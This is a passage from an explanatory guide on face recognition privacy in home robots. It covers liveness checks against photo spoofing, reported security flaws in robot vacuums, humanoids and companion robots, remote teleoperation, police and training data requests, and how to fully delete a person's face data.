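| PolyProtect, with separate secrets for each person | 6% to 50% | 20% |
| SlerpFace, with its default settings | 8% to 79% | 28% |
| MLP-Hash, with one secret shared by everyone | 55% to 82% | 66% |

The MLP-Hash result shows the risk of careless use more than it fairly tests the method, which is meant to use a different secret for each person. The other two schemes made reconstruction much harder but didn't prevent it. Revoking a template also can't undo a leak of the original pictures, since Peter can't replace his face.

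### Photographs and liveness checks

An attacker could try to fool the robot by holding up a reconstructed face, or just a photo from social media. A plain camera records a flat picture whether it is pointed at a person or a photo, and a face model computes whom the face looks like without checking that it is real.

This can also happen by accident. Google lets Nest owners mark a painting or the TV as "not a face", because the cameras sometimes detect faces in them. A robot could make the same mistake with a framed portrait of Ruth's son and conclude that he is at home.

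Liveness checks look for signs of a real person:

- A request to blink or turn the head defeats a still photo, but not always a video.
- A depth or infrared sensor can detect that a photo or screen is flat, but a good mask has depth.
- Software can look for paper texture, screen patterns and blur, which become harder to find as fake pictures improve.

In Han and colleagues' tests, an anti-spoofing network easily rejected the blurry faces made by an older reconstruction method. The researchers passed image files straight to the software, so the tests don't show how well a robot would detect a printed portrait.

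None of these liveness checks helps if an attacker takes over the robot and replaces the camera's signal. They also reject some real people. If a check wrongly rejects 3% of live faces, it adds about 28 false rejects to the earlier example of 950 encounters with residents. Those extra rejects are acceptable if a face unlocks anything important. A robot that asks for a PIN before it reveals private memories has less need of a liveness check, though a robot that already uses a depth sensor to avoid furniture could probably add a basic one cheaply.

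### What has gone wrong in homes

The best-documented failures involve pictures, video and conversations. None of the following cases is known to have exposed face templates.

| Robot | Date | What others could see or do | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| iRobot test vacuums | 2022 | Private pictures, including a woman on the toilet, reached a Facebook group | Test homes |
| Ecovacs vacuums | 2024 | Hackers shouted racist abuse through the speakers | Several homes in the United States |
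| DJI Romo vacuums | February 2026 | Live video, sound and floor plans | Nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries |
| Shark vacuums | Fixed in July 2026 | Live video on some models, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords | Shown on one of the researcher's own vacuums |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Published in August 2026 | Control of movement, cameras and speakers from Bluetooth range | Tested on two robots |
| Eiliko companion robots | October 2026 | Conversations, personal profiles and children's photos | 68,000 robots |

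In the iRobot and Ecovacs cases, people misused the pictures or the robots. The other four are flaws that researchers found and reported. An attacker could have exploited them, but the reports don't show that anyone did.

According to *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy* (Corbett, 2026), iRobot says the woman in the leak was testing a development model and had agreed to share data for AI training by an outside firm. Someone working for iRobot or that firm then posted the pictures, so the leak didn't require a hack. iRobot has not released the agreement's terms, so outsiders can't judge what she had agreed to.

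The Romo case began when software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a new vacuum with a games controller. According to Fortune (2026), Azdoufal extracted the security token for that vacuum, and DJI's servers accepted it for thousands of others. TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* notes that the robots' communications were encrypted throughout. The servers failed to check who owned which robot.

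Shark's vacuums had a similar flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) explains that someone could use a digital certificate taken from one vacuum to control others in the same cloud region. Over 24 hours, the researcher saw about 674,000 vacuums in one region send the kind of reply linked to the command feature, but took over only one they owned. The company fixed the flaw in its cloud, so owners didn't have to install anything.

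Eiliko is the most relevant case for social robots because it shows how much a companion robot's memory can reveal. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, in which Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 children's profiles. The service had also inferred personal details, describing one woman as isolated and unable to trust her family easily. When a reporter asked an Eiliko whether it shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

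Azdoufal could also rewrite the robot's memory, and made it call the reporter Martha and claim that her parents had died. In a robot that recognises faces, an attacker with this access might attach one person's memories to another person's face template. Accurate matching would not prevent this, so the robot has to protect its memories from unauthorised changes as well as unauthorised reading.

Robots may be slower to receive security fixes than other products. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new public database in which 167 of 255 robot flaws could be exploited over a network without a login. Only half had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. The database lists only flaws that people have found and published, so these shares don't show how safe a typical robot is.

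### When a person is watching through the robot

Some robots are designed to let a stranger see into the home. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that human operators would at first control 1X's humanoid NEO. The robot was on sale by October, with an operator steering it through a virtual-reality headset, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian magazine Компьютерра.

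A remote operator can identify a neighbour or a celebrity without face recognition software. Matching faces on the robot therefore gives little privacy if the robot also sends clear video to an operator. Such operators do exist, and although misuse by them is so far mainly a fear, the iRobot leak shows why people take it seriously.

The robot could use face detection to blur people's faces before the video leaves the home, since a remote operator can usually load a dishwasher without seeing them. A resident should approve each remote session, and the robot should announce it aloud so that guests know too. The manufacturer should record who connected and when, but not the video. These measures would also help if someone stole an operator's account.

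### Uses beyond recognising people

**Police requests.** Ring discloses user information in response to valid legal demands. Amazon says it normally notifies the account owner first, but a visitor whose face is in the data is not notified. Ring owners can filter recordings by person, so anyone who gets into the account could quickly find every recorded visit by a particular person.

The larger fear is that one face could be searched for across everybody's cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Ring whether it could do this if police compelled it, and Ring answered "No." Amazon says it doesn't share biometric data through the service that 2,723 police departments use to communicate with residents in its Neighbors app. These are the company's own statements, and a later change to the software could make such a search possible. If face templates exist only on the robot, the manufacturer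 has none to hand over, but the police could still seize the robot.

In one documented case, iRobot's pictures of homes went to an outside firm for AI training. Ring told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that it doesn't train models on Familiar Faces data, but Amazon's letter to Markey made an exception for customers who expressly agree, for example in beta trials. Training is hard to reverse because deleting a picture doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Robot makers should therefore use training pictures from paid volunteers rather than from customers.

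The documented failure was that an outsider could read Eiliko's profiles of people's jobs, relationships and personalities. TechSpot warns that scammers could use these profiles. Advertisers want this kind of information too, but no sale to them has been documented.

Home systems make it easy for one person to watch another. Everyone with access to a Google home, apart from young children, can open its face library. Ring lets only the account owner manage faces but shows the names to other users. In one family described in interviews by He and colleagues, the father controlled all the cameras.

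A robot's records can also matter in disputes. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026), an article on home robots as legal evidence, opens with a husband in Taiwan who suspected his wife of an affair. A jealous partner can learn much less from a robot that keeps no log of visits. If the robot must keep one, each resident should see only their own entries.

### Deleting everything

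Deleting a person's face profile may leave videos of them in place. When a Blink owner deletes a profile, Blink removes the face data and profile pictures but keeps the videos, replacing the name with "Person". If the owner only turns recognition off, Blink keeps unnamed profiles for another 30 days and named ones for up to 180 days, and past events keep their labels.

Many robots with a memory use a vector database, which is designed to find similar embeddings quickly. Some of these databases only mark an entry as deleted at first, and remove the embedding itself when they next rebuild their index. A household of six people with ten embeddings each has only 60 to compare, so an ordinary encrypted file would be fast enough and easier to erase.

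Deleted face data can remain in backups for some time. If Peter asks the robot to forget his face on 1 March and the manufacturer keeps backups for 35 days, the last copy disappears on 5 April. If the manufacturer restores a backup made before his request, it also restores his face template. The software can prevent this by keeping a list of deleted profile numbers, without names or faces, and deleting those profiles again after any restoration. It can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the person asks to be forgotten. This makes every copy unreadable, as long as no backup contains the key.

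The checklist assumes that the person wants everything deleted, not just their face:

| Where data can remain | What to do |
|---|---|
| Vector database | Delete every embedding of the person, rebuild the index and clear temporary copies |
| Pictures and videos | Delete enrolment pictures and saved scenes, and remove the person's name from any shared recording that has to stay |
| Duplicate profiles | Before deleting the template, use it to search for similar profiles; confirm whose they are, because one may belong to a relative |
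| Conversations | Delete the originals and any summaries, including facts stored in other people's profiles |
| Backups | Tell the person the date on which the last copy expires, and repeat the deletion after any restoration |
| Other companies | Instruct cloud providers, support contractors and training partners to delete their copies, and get written confirmation |
| Resale or return of the robot | Delete cloud profiles first, because a reset may not remove them; then erase the robot's memory and keys, remove any memory card and unlink the account |
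| Closure or sale of the maker | Warn owners while the app still works, let them save their own memories, delete all face data before selling the company's assets, and leave the robot able to erase itself offline |
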